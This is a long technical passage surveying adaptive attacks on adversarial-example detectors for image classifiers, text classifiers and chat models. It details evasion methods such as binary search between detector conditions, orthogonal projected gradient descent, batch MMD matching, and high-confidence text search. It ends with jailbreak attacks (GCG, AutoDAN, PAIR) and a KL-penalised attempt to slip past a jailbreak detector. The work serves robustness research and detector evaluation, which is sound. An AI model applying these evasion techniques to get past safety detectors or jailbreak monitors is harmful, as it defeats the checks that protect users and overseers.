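As the learning rate rose, the attacks got better at passing the noise check and worse at passing the check on steps to a chosen class. Yu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that attackers can't satisfy both conditions at once. The worst-case detection rate of 49.0% was a clear improvement over feature squeezing, which caught at most 0.3% of adaptive attacks in the same setting.

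The detector would still have been hard to use. In the earlier example of an image service with 100 adversarial images among 100,000, it would catch about 49 and flag 19,980 normal images, or roughly 400 false alarms for each attack caught. Checking one normal image took about five seconds. On CIFAR-10, the worst-case detection rate fell to 37.4% at the same false positive rate. Yu and colleagues explain that both of their assumptions fail there, because the classifier tolerated much less noise and the images were further from the decision boundary. They recommend the detector only where the assumptions hold.

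### Searching between the two conditions

Normal images satisfy both conditions, so the claim that the conditions exclude each other cannot be true of images in general. An attacker needs an image that the classifier mislabels with enough confidence to withstand noise, but not so much confidence that the label takes too long to change. Tramèr and colleagues looked for such images on the straight line between the original image and a confident adversarial example.

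They first ran 100 steps of PGD to produce the confident example $x'$, and then considered the mixtures

$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)x$$

At $\alpha = 1$, the image is deep in the wrong class. As $\alpha$ falls, it moves back towards the boundary and eventually returns to its correct class. Every mixture stays within the perturbation limit because it lies between two images that do. Tramèr and colleagues often found a mixture that passed both checks.

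Their first version tried 1,000 mixtures for each image. This took several minutes per image because the detector runs its own attack on every mixture. The first version also sometimes missed the acceptable range when it was very narrow. They replaced it with a binary search. If a mixture withstands noise but needs too many steps to change its label, the search moves closer to the boundary. If the mixture is close to the boundary but fails the noise check, the search moves back towards the confident example. If it fails both checks, the search starts again with a new confident example.

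With the same perturbation limits as in the original paper, this attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet. The detector caught none of the adversarial examples on either dataset.

Tramèr and colleagues had suspected that the original four-term loss was too complicated to optimise and that the first term would overwhelm the others. Yu and colleagues had chosen $\lambda$ to make the first term dominate, so that nearly every attack would fool the classifier. The conflict they observed may therefore have been partly between terms in the loss, as in Kalita and Singh's adaptive attack, and not only between the two conditions.

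The implementation also weakened the second condition. The detector's code left out the sign operation on the gradient, which normally keeps the steps of L-infinity PGD the same size. The gradient of cross-entropy can be 0.00001 or less when the classifier is confident and close to 1 when two classes are nearly tied, so the step size varied enormously. The number of steps therefore depended heavily on confidence and was a poor measure of the distance to the boundary.

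This may also explain an odd result in the original paper. At a false positive rate of 10% and the limit of 0.1, about 32% of oblivious attacks with the margin loss passed the detector, compared with 8.5% of those with cross-entropy. Tramèr and colleagues normally see the two losses differ by only a few percentage points. They think the detector would probably have worked better with the sign included, although Yu and colleagues told them the omission was deliberate.

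Tramèr and colleagues did not test a version of the detector with that change or try logit matching against it. The binary search would still apply to such a version, because it takes no gradients through the detector and requires only the result of each check. It would succeed only if the line still contains a point that passes both checks.

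## Attacks on the classifier and a trained detector together

Unlike the binary search, an attack on a neural network detector can use the detector's gradient to lower its suspicion score directly. The same perturbation has to fool both the classifier and the detector, and a change that helps fool one can make the other harder to fool.

### A detector trained on mimicry examples

The logits of mimicry examples still differ detectably from normal logits. Hosseini and colleagues trained a new detector on the logits of examples from their mimicry attack. At a false positive rate of 5%, it detected 62.7% of them, whereas the detector trained on Carlini-Wagner examples had detected at most 1.6%.

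When the detector's own loss was added to the mimicry loss, each step also made the detector more likely to accept the image, and the detection rate fell to 1.7%. Retraining the detector against this adaptive attack for 25 rounds hardly helped. The retrained detector caught 83.1% of attacked images before the attack took it into account, but only 2.9% afterwards. Both adaptive results are below 5%, so the detector flagged attacked images less often than normal ones.

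*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) trains detectors on attacks against themselves and describes the process as a minimax game. The attacker changes the image to maximise the detector's loss, and the defender changes the detector's parameters to minimise it. Nobody can compute the attacker's best change exactly, so training approximates it with PGD. A retrained detector learns to recognise only the attacks that PGD found during training.

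Hosseini and colleagues conclude that defenders cannot use logit statistics to detect adversarial examples. Their evidence comes from one dataset, one classifier and one detector design. A different design might have resisted for longer, but there is reason to doubt that it would have resisted indefinitely. The detector's only input is 20 numbers (ten logits and their averages under noise). If an attacker can match all of them to those of a normal image, no detector with these inputs can distinguish the two images, whatever its size or training.

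The attacker's success then depends on the classifier, specifically on how freely the attacker can move its logits. This conclusion seems fairly safe for ordinary image classifiers at a perturbation limit of 8/255. The experiment doesn't show whether it holds at much smaller limits or for classifiers trained to resist attacks. The experiment also assumes that the attacker has the detector's weights. When the attacker lacked them, 37.3% of mimicry examples passed the first retrained detector, so keeping a detector secret has some value until an attacker trains a good replica.

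### Why a weighted sum can fail

The usual way to attack a classifier and a detector together is to minimise a weighted sum:

$$L(x', t) + \lambda\, g(x')$$

Here $L$ is the classifier's loss for the target class $t$, $g$ is the detector's suspicion score, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Bryniarski and colleagues describe the typical failure as perturbation waste, in which the attack lowers one term far more than necessary while the other condition remains unmet. For example, an image might keep its correct label but end with a suspicion score far below the threshold, with most of the permitted perturbation used to lower a score that was already low enough.

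A short calculation shows how sensitive the result is to $\lambda$. Let $a$ be the gradient of $L$, $b$ the gradient of $g$, and $\theta$ the angle between them. If the two gradients partly oppose each other, so that $\cos\theta$ is negative, a small step against the weighted sum lowers both terms only when

$$|\cos\theta| \;<\; \frac{\lambda\,\|b\|}{\|a\|} \;<\; \frac{1}{|\cos\theta|}$$

If the classifier's and detector's gradients have equal length and a cosine of −0.8, $\lambda$ has to lie between 0.8 and 1.25. With a smaller $\lambda$, the step makes the image look more suspicious to the detector, and with a larger one it moves the image back towards its correct label. If the detector's gradient is ten times as long as the classifier's, the range is 0.08 to 0.125.

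The angle between the classifier's and detector's gradients changes as the attack alters the image, and so do their lengths. With targeted cross-entropy, for example, the classifier's gradient with respect to the logits shrinks as the target's probability approaches one, so a weight $\lambda$ that suited the start of the attack may let the detector's term dominate later. Bryniarski and colleagues point out that $\lambda$ has to work at both the start and the end of the optimisation, and that in the worst case no single value does.

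### Selective and orthogonal steps

The first remedy, selective gradient descent, drops the sum. Each step lowers only the classifier's loss if the classifier's label is not yet $t$, and only the suspicion score if it is. Unlike ordinary PGD, the attack therefore never uses perturbation to raise the classifier's confidence after the label has changed.

Selective descent can still go round in circles. When the gradients point in nearly opposite directions, a step that lowers the suspicion score restores the original label, and the next step changes the label but raises the score again. Orthogonal projected gradient descent prevents this by removing the part of each step that affects the other goal. When the classifier still needs fooling, the attack replaces $a$ with

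$$a_\perp = a - \frac{a\cdot b}{\|b\|^2}\, b$$

This vector is perpendicular to $b$, so a small step along it leaves the suspicion score unchanged. When the label is already $t$, the attack similarly removes the component of $b$ along $a$. The paper's printed formula swaps the two gradients in the projection, which would only rescale the step, but the text makes the intention clear.

Suppose the gradient of the classifier's loss is $a = (1, 0)$ and the gradient of the suspicion score is $b = (-0.8, 0.6)$, so their cosine is −0.8. A step of length 0.1 against $a$ lowers the loss by 0.1 but raises the suspicion score by 0.08. The component of $a$ orthogonal to $b$ is $(0.36, 0.48)$. A step of the same length against this component lowers the loss by only 0.06, which is 40% less, but leaves the suspicion score unchanged, so the attack doesn't have to undo an increase later.

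This is exact only for very small steps along the gradient itself. Taking the sign of each component, as L-infinity PGD usually does, would change the direction and lose the right angle. No choice of steps will succeed if every image within the perturbation limit either keeps its correct label or looks suspicious.

### Results against published detectors

Bryniarski and colleagues tested the attack on four detectors published between 2019 and 2021. The honeypot defence trains the classifier to respond strongly to planted patterns of small squares, which are meant to attract an attacker's optimiser. It flags an image if the classifier's internal values resemble its response to those patterns. Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network on the classifier's internal values. The other two are the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID) and SPAM, which was adapted from methods for finding messages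 hidden in images.

The honeypot's developers had reported that adaptive attacks succeeded 2% of the time at a perturbation limit of 0.01. At the same limit and a realistic false positive rate of 5%, selective descent, which avoids wasted effort, succeeded 99.8% of the time and orthogonal descent 100%. Removing the conflict between gradients, as orthogonal descent does, made a clear difference only when the detector was allowed to flag half of all normal images. Orthogonal descent then succeeded 93% of the time and selective descent 50.5%.

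*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) lists results for all four detectors and two newer ones, BEYOND and RLT. BEYOND uses a separate pretrained network to compare an image with altered copies. RLT, the paper's own detector, checks whether the classifier's layers are consistent with one another. The table converts the paper's figures into the share of attacks that fooled both classifier and detector.

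| Detector | Limit 0.01, 5% false positives | Limit 0.01, 50% false positives | Limit 8/255, 5% false positives | Limit 8/255, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 100% | 93.0% | 100% | 92.0% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | 37.4% | 16.3% | 100% | 71.8% |
| SID | 93.1% | 76.6% | 100% | 98.4% |
| SPAM | 98.8% | 54.0% | 100% | 62.0% |
| BEYOND | 11.6% | 1.2% | 86.2% | 51.8% |
| RLT | 24.6% | 0.4% | 66.3% | 19.2% |

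A detector that flagged images at random would miss 95% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate and half of them at a 50% rate. At the 8/255 limit, the four older detectors did worse than random flagging, and BEYOND was close to random at the 50% false positive rate. Only RLT was clearly better than random in every column.

Dense Layer Analysis stopped 62.6% of attacks when the perturbation limit was 0.01, but none when it was 8/255, about three times larger. Within the smaller limit, there may often be no image that fools both the classifier and the detector.

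However, the rows are not a fair comparison of the detectors. Yun and colleagues label the table as CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-110 classifier, but they probably copied the four older rows from the original attack paper, since their honeypot figures match it exactly. The experiments in that paper used the detectors' own classifiers, and one of the experiments used ImageNet.

### Matching a whole batch at every layer

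Orthogonal descent needs the gradient of a specific detector. *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* (Kaya, Zafar and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack meant to make adversarial images that many detectors classify as normal. The statistical indistinguishability attack (SIA) optimises a batch of images together so that the classifier's internal values for the batch have the same distribution as those for normal images.

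The attack measures the difference between two sets of images with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This uses a similarity function $k$, which is 1 for identical internal values and falls towards zero as they move apart. For normal images $x$ and attacked images $u$,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(u,u')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,u)]$$

Here $x'$ and $u'$ are more images drawn from the same two sets. The discrepancy is zero when the distributions are the same. Suppose normal images of B have margins of 1 and 3 equally often, and a mimicry attack gives every image the average margin of 2. The averages match, but with $k = e^{-(x-u)^2/2}$ the squared discrepancy is 0.35, because the attacked images all have the same margin. An attacker who gives half of the images a margin of 1 and the other half a margin of 3 reduces the discrepancy to zero.

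SIA adds this discrepancy, multiplied by a weight $\gamma$, to the usual cross-entropy for each image's target class:

$$\gamma\,\mathrm{MMD}_i(X_g, X') + \sum_j L(x'_j, t_j)$$

$X'$ is the attacked batch, and $i$ is the layer whose values it should match. $X_g$ is a set of normal images with the same mix of predicted classes as the attack's targets. The attack averages the discrepancy over three such sets to avoid imitating the chance features of one sample. Kaya and colleagues optimised 250 images at a time, with 200 steps of PGD and an L-infinity limit of 0.03.

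The main target was SAMMD, a detector that applies an MMD test to the classifier's penultimate layer, the one just before the logits. Against ordinary attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, SAMMD detected every batch of 50 adversarial images, and for some attacks 30 were enough. When SIA matched the penultimate layer, SAMMD detected 1% of batches of 100, below the test's expected false positive rate of 5%. But similar tests on earlier layers, up to the fourteenth, still detected 80% to 100% of the same batches.

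Matching normal features at a late layer leaves the earlier layers largely unconstrained, because each layer discards information. Many different patterns of internal values can produce the same final features, just as many images can produce the same logits. An attack that matches only the final features may therefore produce values in earlier layers that no normal image would.

When SIA matched the fifth layer, the test on that layer detected 3% of batches, but the test on the fourteenth detected all of them. The match must have been incomplete, because the classifier computes later layers from earlier ones, so identical distributions at layer five would have produced identical distributions at every later layer. The tests compare averaged-down versions of each layer's values, which can hide small differences that later layers amplify. Kaya and colleagues also found that an attack on one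 layer sometimes defeated the test on another, as with the eighth and eleventh. They suggest that these layers extract similar features because they work at the same image scale.

They solved this by adding up the discrepancies of all layers. The classifier still assigned 97% of the attacked images to their target classes, and tests on individual layers detected at most 3% of batches of 100 images. The parameter $\gamma$ sets how much success the attacker trades for concealment. The detection rates in the next table are SAMMD's for batches of 300 images.

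| Weight $\gamma$ | Attacks that reached their target | Batches detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% |
| 32 | 97% | 6% |
| 128 | 58% | 0.3% |

Kaya and colleagues report that SIA defeated SAMMD and four detectors that examine one image at a time, without being adapted to any of them. The developers of three of these five detectors had tested them against adaptive attacks and called them secure, but SIA reduced those detectors' performance to near chance. SIA was only moderately successful when the attacker optimised the images on a substitute classifier, and it was less effective against a detector that could examine more than a thousand adversarial images together.

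Logit mimicry is a special case of matching normal activations at a single late layer. It can defeat a detector that uses only logits, but it doesn't ensure that activations in earlier layers look normal, and most recent detectors use those layers.

### USAD

In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that MMD is a poor test for small batches because it mainly measures whether the average has shifted. Their detector also uses the penultimate layer but combines two other measurements.

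Variance discrepancy compares how widely the internal values spread within each batch. The spread is

$$V = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x)] - \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]$$

and the detector squares the difference between the two batches. In the example with margins of 1 and 3, the spread is 0.43 for the normal images and zero for the mimicry examples. The second measurement is a relative of the noise tests. It adds Gaussian noise to each image many times, records how the internal values vary together, and compares these patterns between the batches.

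For the adaptive attacks, Zhou and colleagues used PGD to jointly raise the classifier's cross-entropy and lower the detection measurement they were attacking. The table gives the share of adversarial batches detected on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 5% and a perturbation limit of 4/255.

| Measurement | Ordinary PGD, 10 images | Adaptive, 10 images | Adaptive, 20 images | Adaptive, 50 images |
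|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance only | 100% | 18.6% | 32.6% | 61.4% |
| Noise response only | 48.6% | 38.8% | 71.4% | 91.4% |
| Both (USAD) | 100% | 81.8% | 99.8% | 100% |

The variance measurement was the best at detecting ordinary attacks and the easiest to evade. It reduces a whole batch to one number, so the attacker only has to bring that number back to normal. The noise response involves many numbers, which are harder to bring back to normal all at once.

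The combined result is surprisingly high. If one attack had suppressed both measurements as much as the separate attacks suppressed each one, a detector that flagged a batch whenever either test did would have caught at most 57.4% of batches of ten. USAD combines the measurements differently and can be more sensitive than such a detector. The gap may also exist because the two goals conflict or because the attack on the combined score was poorly optimised. A version of the attack with orthogonal steps would help distinguish these explanations.

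The attack was probably weaker than SIA, because its perturbation limit was about half as large and it targeted statistics of a single layer. Kaya and colleagues also searched for the weight that concealed their images best while at least 95% of the attacks still succeeded. Zhou and colleagues' table of adaptive results gives detection rates but not the share of images that still fooled the classifier, so it doesn't show the trade-off between the attack's two goals.

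A batch test also needs several attacks to arrive together, so it suits a defender who expects bursts of attacks but would do little against isolated ones. When ten of the 50 images in each batch were adversarial examples made with ordinary PGD, USAD detected 35.0% of batches and the variance measurement alone detected 77.8%. In the image service with 100 adversarial images among 100,000, a batch of 50 would contain 0.05 adversarial images on average.

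### Layer inconsistency

RLT examines one image at a time, and all its parts are fitted only on normal images. Yun and colleagues base it on the observation that an adversarial perturbation tends to grow abruptly at a few places in the network. They compared clean images with altered copies across 12 combinations of dataset and classifier, and measured how much the difference grew between two layers. This growth exceeded their limit for harmless alterations in 87.5% of attacked copies and 3.6% of copies they had only cropped, flipped or made noisy.

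Recovery testing is one of two substitutes the detector uses for the missing original at test time. It trains small networks to reconstruct the earlier layers from the last one. If the attacker has made the last layer look like B while an earlier layer still looks like A, the reconstruction should fail at that earlier layer. The score is high when the errors are large and concentrated in a few layers. The test targets the kind of trace SIA left when it matched only the penultimate layer.

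Logit-layer testing covers the last step, from internal values to logits. It applies a few learned alterations $W_g$ to the image and compares how much the prediction changes with how much the internal values change:

$$\mathrm{LT}(x) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\Big[\ln\big(H(p)\,\Delta p_g + \epsilon\big) - \ln\big(\Delta h_g + \epsilon\big)\Big]$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the softmax output on the unaltered image. $\Delta p_g$ is the squared distance between the altered copy's softmax output and an output with full confidence in the original label. $\Delta h_g$ is the average squared change in the internal values. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the logarithms finite.

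Suppose an alteration changes a clean image's output from (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) to (0.85, 0.12, 0.03). The original output's entropy is 0.38, and $\Delta p$ is 0.038. The same alteration might change the output of an attacked image on the boundary, with the label B, from (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) to (0.60, 0.38, 0.02). For this image, the original output's entropy is 0.78, and $\Delta p$ is 0.74. If the internal values change equally in both cases, the attacked image's score is about 3.7 higher.

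RLT converts each score to the number of standard deviations it would lie from the mean if the scores of normal images followed a bell curve, then adds the squares of the two results. Squaring makes the test two-sided, so unusually low scores also count as suspicious. An attacker who simply raises the margin pushes both the entropy and the logit-layer score towards such low values.

Against ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10, RLT's AUROC was 96% or higher in most cases. But the logit-layer score depended heavily on confidence, which an attacker can adjust. Without the entropy factor, the score's AUROC fell from 98.6% to 59.4% against PGD and from 99.6% to 57.1% against AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks.

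In addition to orthogonal descent, Yun and colleagues attacked the complete detector with a weighted sum. The attack minimised

$$-L(x', y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{RLT}(x')$$

where $y$ is the true label. They used BPDA for the parts of the detector without useful gradients. At a limit of 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%, the classifier and detector together stopped between 20.7% and 23.4% of these attacks, compared with 33.7% for orthogonal descent. The weighted sum can therefore be the stronger attack, and a defender has to test both.

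The attack may also not have been at its strongest. Of the three weights tried (0.25, 0.5 and 1), the largest gave the attacker the best result at every threshold, so the best weight may be above 1. At a weight of 1, the result at the 5% threshold had a standard deviation of eight points over five runs. An attacker who kept the best attempt on each image would do better than the average the paper reports.

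Separate attacks on the two scores suggest that the logit-layer score is easier to evade. Against the weighted-sum attack, at a false positive rate of 50%, the defence stopped 46.5% of attacks when it used only the logit-layer score, about as many as random flagging would stop, and 75.6% when it used only recovery testing. Against orthogonal descent, at a false positive rate of 5%, each score alone stopped about 17% of attacks, and the two combined stopped more.

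Yun and colleagues also argue that the detector is strong because fooling the classifier conflicts with evading recovery testing. On images that PGD had already made the classifier mislabel, the gradients for these two goals had a median cosine of −0.76. They were opposed on 99.8% of the images, which the paper calls a strong local trade-off. But at a cosine of −0.76, a step orthogonal to one gradient still makes about 65% of the normal progress along the other. An attacker would also no longer need to push these images further into the wrong class. On clean images, where an attack begins, the median cosine was only −0.03.

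Yun and colleagues also ran an attack without gradients to check that the detector's success didn't come from hidden gradients, and the defence stopped 97.6% of its attempts. But that attack queried only the classifier, so the result can't show whether the detector's own gradients are misleading. They acknowledge that the weighted attack puts substantial strain on their detector and that the detector needs to be tested against stronger attacks. When the classifier was trained on adversarial examples, the weighted attack failed 93% of the time.

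### GraphRectify

Detectors that use a classifier's internal values stop working when the defender replaces the classifier. *GraphRectify* addresses this problem. Its detector converts the values from each of four stages of the classifier into a vector of 128 numbers. It links the vectors by similarity, and a small graph network computes a suspicion score from the vectors and their links. When the classifier changes, the defender keeps the graph network and trains only the parts that translate the new classifier's values, using the old classifier's values for the same image as a guide.

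The attacks maximise

$$L_{\text{cls}}(x', y) - L_{\text{det}}(x', \text{normal})$$

The attack's objective has one term that rewards wrong labels and another that penalises images the detector doesn't accept as normal. Across three datasets and three changes of classifier, the detector reached an average AUROC of 87.7%, compared with 84.0% for one trained from scratch on the new classifier. The attacks cut the classifier's accuracy to 9%, but the paper doesn't give the share of attacks that fooled both networks at a low false positive rate.

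Both terms had a weight of one in every experiment, which can lead to perturbation waste. Suppose an image has nearly fooled both networks, so that the true label has a probability of 0.001 and the detector gives a 5% probability of an attack. With cross-entropy as the classifier's loss, the first term's gradient has a magnitude of 0.999 at the true label's logit, while the second term's gradient has a magnitude of 0.05 at the detector's output. The attack therefore keeps optimizing against the classifier long after the label has changed and does less against the detector, whereas selective descent would switch to the detector once the label had changed.

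The results fit this explanation.

| Attack | Steps | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Fast sign | 1 | 83.6% |
| PGD | 20 | 87.4% |
| Margin loss | 40 | 88.5% |
| APGD-style | 100 | 91.2% |

The detector's AUROC was lowest against attacks with one step and highest against attacks with a hundred. More steps should have lowered it if the attacks had been good at evading the detector. The attacks also differ in ways other than length, and some of the single-step images may have looked more normal because they kept their correct labels. Even so, the extra steps seem to have helped mainly against the classifier.

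The test may have another weakness. During training, the detector treats the old classifier's values as constants and passes no gradient through them. If the attacks did the same, they ignored one of the ways the pixels affect the suspicion score. A harder test would let the gradient through and replace the fixed sum with selective or orthogonal steps. This would take little extra work, since Bryniarski and colleagues' method changes only a few lines of an ordinary PGD attack.

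## Matching confidence in text classifiers and language models

An attack on an image can follow a gradient because a pixel can change by any small amount. Words can't change this way, since there is nothing halfway between "worst" and "tough". A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding, and an attacker can compute the gradient of a loss with respect to those numbers. But following the gradient usually leads to a point that doesn't match any word. The attacker can still use the gradient to choose which word to replace and to find promising replacements, but then has to run the model on each candidate to see whether it helps.

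Most attacks on text classifiers are therefore searches. A greedy search tries one replacement after another until the label changes, while a genetic algorithm mutates whole sentences and keeps the best. Text has no equivalent of the 8/255 limit on pixel changes in images, so the attacker instead requires the new text to be grammatical and to keep roughly the same meaning.

### Searches that stop at the boundary

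A text attack that stops at the first changed label tends to leave the classifier with low confidence in that label, as a minimal attack on images does. *ADDMU* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2022) showed that detectors had come to rely on this low confidence. The gap between the classifier's two largest probabilities was small for the adversarial texts that a leading detector caught and large for those it missed.

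They then let the search continue until the wrong label had a probability of at least 0.9 (0.7 on one dataset), which raised the average confidence to about that of normal text. This is the counterpart of raising $\kappa$. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, human raters scored how well the meaning survived at 3.90 out of 5, only slightly below the 3.96 for ordinary attacks.

Against these texts, the detector's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of attacks caught, was between 31% and 48% in four tests. The detector still did better than random guessing, with AUROCs between 73% and 85% in the same tests. Yin and colleagues therefore overstate its failure when they call the F1 scores worse than random guessing, which they put at 50%. If the threshold allowed 10% false positives, as in their main experiments, the F1 scores imply that the detector caught 20% to 35% of attacks,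 while flagging 10% of texts at random would have caught 10%.

Their own detector switches off random units of the classifier, masks random words, and measures how uncertain the predictions become. It improved on earlier detectors by 3.6 points of AUROC for ordinary attacks and by 6.0 points for high-confidence ones. However, the high-confidence attacks had to reach a target confidence but did not have to keep the classifier's confidence high when words were masked.

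### Removing one word at a time

Mosca, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, built a detector on the idea that an attack on text depends on a few replaced words. If $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text with word $i$ replaced by an "unknown" token, the score for that word is

$$\mathrm{WDR}_i = z_{\hat{y}}(x_{\setminus i}) - \max_{j \ne \hat{y}} z_j(x_{\setminus i})$$

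This is the margin of the original prediction after the word is removed, and it is negative if the label changes. In the paper's example, the attack replaced "worst" with "tough" and "sick" with "silly" in a negative film review, which made the classifier label the review positive.

| Review | Nothing removed | "worst" or "tough" removed | "sick" or "silly" removed | "absolutely" removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
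| Original | 6.89 | 3.43 | 6.76 | 6.86 |
| Attacked | 4.02 | −3.64 | −2.75 | 0.79 |

With two classes, these starting margins correspond to confidences of 99.9% and 98.2%, so a confidence threshold would hardly separate the two reviews. Removing words separates them easily. Even removing "absolutely", which the attack did not change, eliminates most of the attacked review's margin but almost none of the original's.

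The detector sorts the scores of all the words and passes them to a classifier made of small decision trees. Mosca and colleagues trained it on 3,000 film reviews, half of them attacked. It caught 94.2% of attacks, with an F1 score of 92.1%. An older detector that swaps rare words for common ones caught 82.7%, with an F1 score of 89.5%. The new detector also worked without retraining on most other classifiers, datasets and attacks. Its F1 score fell to between 68% and 76% on very short reviews, where a single ordinary word can decide the label.

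The false positive rate is high for practical use. In one test the detector caught 95.2% of attacks but also flagged 10.5% of normal reviews. With a lower threshold, it caught 98.4% of attacks and flagged 17.7% of normal reviews. The rarity of attacks is a reason not to lower the threshold, although Mosca and colleagues suggest doing so particularly where attacks are rare and false alarms do little harm. With 100 attacks among 100,000 texts, the lower threshold would catch about three more attacks and add about 7,200 false alarms.

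They leave adaptive attacks to future work and expect new ones that don't depend on a few words. Such an attack would involve searching for a text whose label stays the same when any single word is removed, much as an attack on feature squeezing involves searching for an image whose label stays the same after smoothing. The search would be slow, because checking each candidate requires running the classifier once for every word. The defender also has to do this for every text received.

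### DA³

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *DA³*, tried to design an attack that produces adversarial texts with normal confidence. They compared normal texts with adversarial ones from an existing attack. Most normal texts had a confidence above 0.9, while on one dataset most adversarial texts were below 0.6. The adversarial texts also tended to lie further from the training data in Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the data vary in each direction.

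Instead of optimising each text separately, DA³ trains a language model to propose replacement words. During training, up to 30% of the tokens are masked, the model fills the gaps, and the resulting embeddings go straight into the classifier under attack. Because embeddings are continuous, the gradient can pass through them to the language model. Training changes only a small set of added weights, and it minimises the sum of two losses:

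$$L_{\text{conf}} = \frac{e^{p_y}}{e^{p_y} + e^{p_t}}, \qquad L_{\text{dist}} = \ln \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

Here $p_y$ and $p_t$ are the classifier's probabilities for the true and the wrong label, $h$ is the embedding of the altered text, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the training data. With two classes, the first loss falls from 0.73, when the classifier is certain of the true label, to 0.27, when it is certain of the wrong one. This loss has no target value, so it pushes confidence up without limit rather than matching the confidence of normal text. The second loss keeps the text close to the training data.

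To attack a sentence, DA³ first ranks its words by importance. It then masks them one at a time and tries replacements from the trained model until the label changes or it has altered 40% of the tokens.

Wang and colleagues report the share of texts that both fool the classifier and pass a detector, labeled "Evades both" in the next table. They say the detectors' thresholds were set at a 99% false positive rate, which presumably means the 99th percentile of the training data, or 1% false positives. The table gives results for a confidence detector and a BERT classifier on four standard language tasks.

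| Dataset | DA³ fools classifier | DA³ evades both | No confidence loss, fools classifier | No confidence loss, evades both | Best older attack, evades both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 77.2% | 54.2% | 98.3% | 47.3% | 57.6% |
| CoLA (grammar) | 96.6% | 93.7% | 97.4% | 93.2% | 95.6% |
| RTE (entailment) | 98.5% | 72.1% | 98.5% | 70.7% | 79.6% |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 99.2% | 74.9% | 99.2% | 73.2% | 72.4% |

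The confidence loss made a clear difference only on SST-2. There it cut the share of successful attacks that the detector caught from 52% to 30%, but it also made the attack fail much more often. On the other three datasets it gained less than two points. Older attacks that ignore confidence did better than DA³ on three of the four datasets. DA³ ranked higher on RoBERTa, a related classifier, where it was the best attack on three datasets.

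A simpler loss, ordinary cross-entropy towards the wrong label, worked about as well as the DA³ losses. When Wang and colleagues trained the generator with it, 63.0% of the SST-2 texts fooled the classifier and passed the confidence detector, compared with 54.2% for the DA³ losses. The DA³ losses did better on RTE and MRPC, by about 2.5 and 5.9 points.

DA³'s gains may be small because it applies its confidence loss only while training the generator. The search that produces the final sentence still stops as soon as the label changes, without requiring the sentence to have normal confidence. The high-confidence search in *ADDMU* imposes that requirement directly.

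Adversarial sentences generated using BERT also fooled Llama 2, a much larger language model that the attack had no access to, in 18% to 59% of cases, depending on the dataset. The confidence detector lowered these rates by at most six percentage points.

### Single Pass Detection

At each position in its answer, a chat model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary (32,000 tokens in Llama 2), so an attacker has no single wrong label to target. The attack here is a jailbreak, a prompt worded so that the model answers a harmful request it would otherwise refuse.

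Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, detect jailbreak prompts from the start of the model's answer. Their detector, SPD, records $-\ln p$ for the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first five positions. A support vector machine trained on harmless and attacked prompts then classifies these 250 numbers. SPD doesn't need a second model or altered copies of the prompt.

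First-token entropy can reveal a jailbreak because a harmless prompt usually leaves the model with one or two likely first tokens, while a jailbreak leaves more. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) likewise reports lower confidence in the first token under jailbreak prompts in almost all cases. Candogan and colleagues offer the partial explanation that attacks minimising cross-entropy lower the logits of every token except the one they want. By itself, that would make the model more certain. The higher entropy suggests that these searches, like those against text classifiers, tend to stop soon after they succeed.

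The table shows the share of successful jailbreaks that SPD caught and the share of harmless prompts it flagged. GCG uses gradients to search for tokens to add to the prompt, AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm, and PAIR has another language model rewrite the prompt. The harmless prompts are general instructions and factual questions. For the three GPT models, SPD received only the five most likely tokens at each of 25 positions.

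| Model | GCG caught | AutoDAN caught | PAIR caught | Instructions flagged | Questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 99.8% | 100% | – | 0.3% | 0% |
| Vicuna | 99.0% | 95.8% | 79.3% | 12.5% | 11.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.0% | 98.0% | – | 13.0% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4 | 60.0% | 100% | – | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.3% | – | 71.0% | 16.5% | 10.8% |

The GPT-4 figures are based on only 40 attacks. SPD performs much better on Llama 2 than on the other models. If 100 of 100,000 prompts were attacks, it would raise about 40 false alarms on Llama 2 and almost 12,000 on Vicuna, assuming the same mix of harmless prompts as in the test.

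SPD's detection also depends on which attacks it was trained on. On Vicuna, a version trained only on GCG caught 98% of GCG attacks and none from AutoDAN, and a version trained only on AutoDAN did the reverse. SPD therefore seems to learn the signatures of particular families of attack rather than a general difference between normal and abnormal logits. It can also mistake unfamiliar harmless prompts for attacks. On Vicuna, it flagged 67.6% of programming prompts, and adding 200 of them to its training data lowered the rate to 8.6%.

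### The KL test on Llama 2

To test whether a jailbreak could keep normal logits, Candogan and colleagues added a KL term to the GCG attack on Llama 2 that penalised divergence between the model's output and the average output for harmless prompts. In the example they show, the ordinary attack succeeded at step 25, while the attack with the KL term had not succeeded after 500 steps. The result was the same for every harmful behaviour in their dataset, with two random seeds each. Ordinary attacks usually succeeded within 20 to 300 steps.

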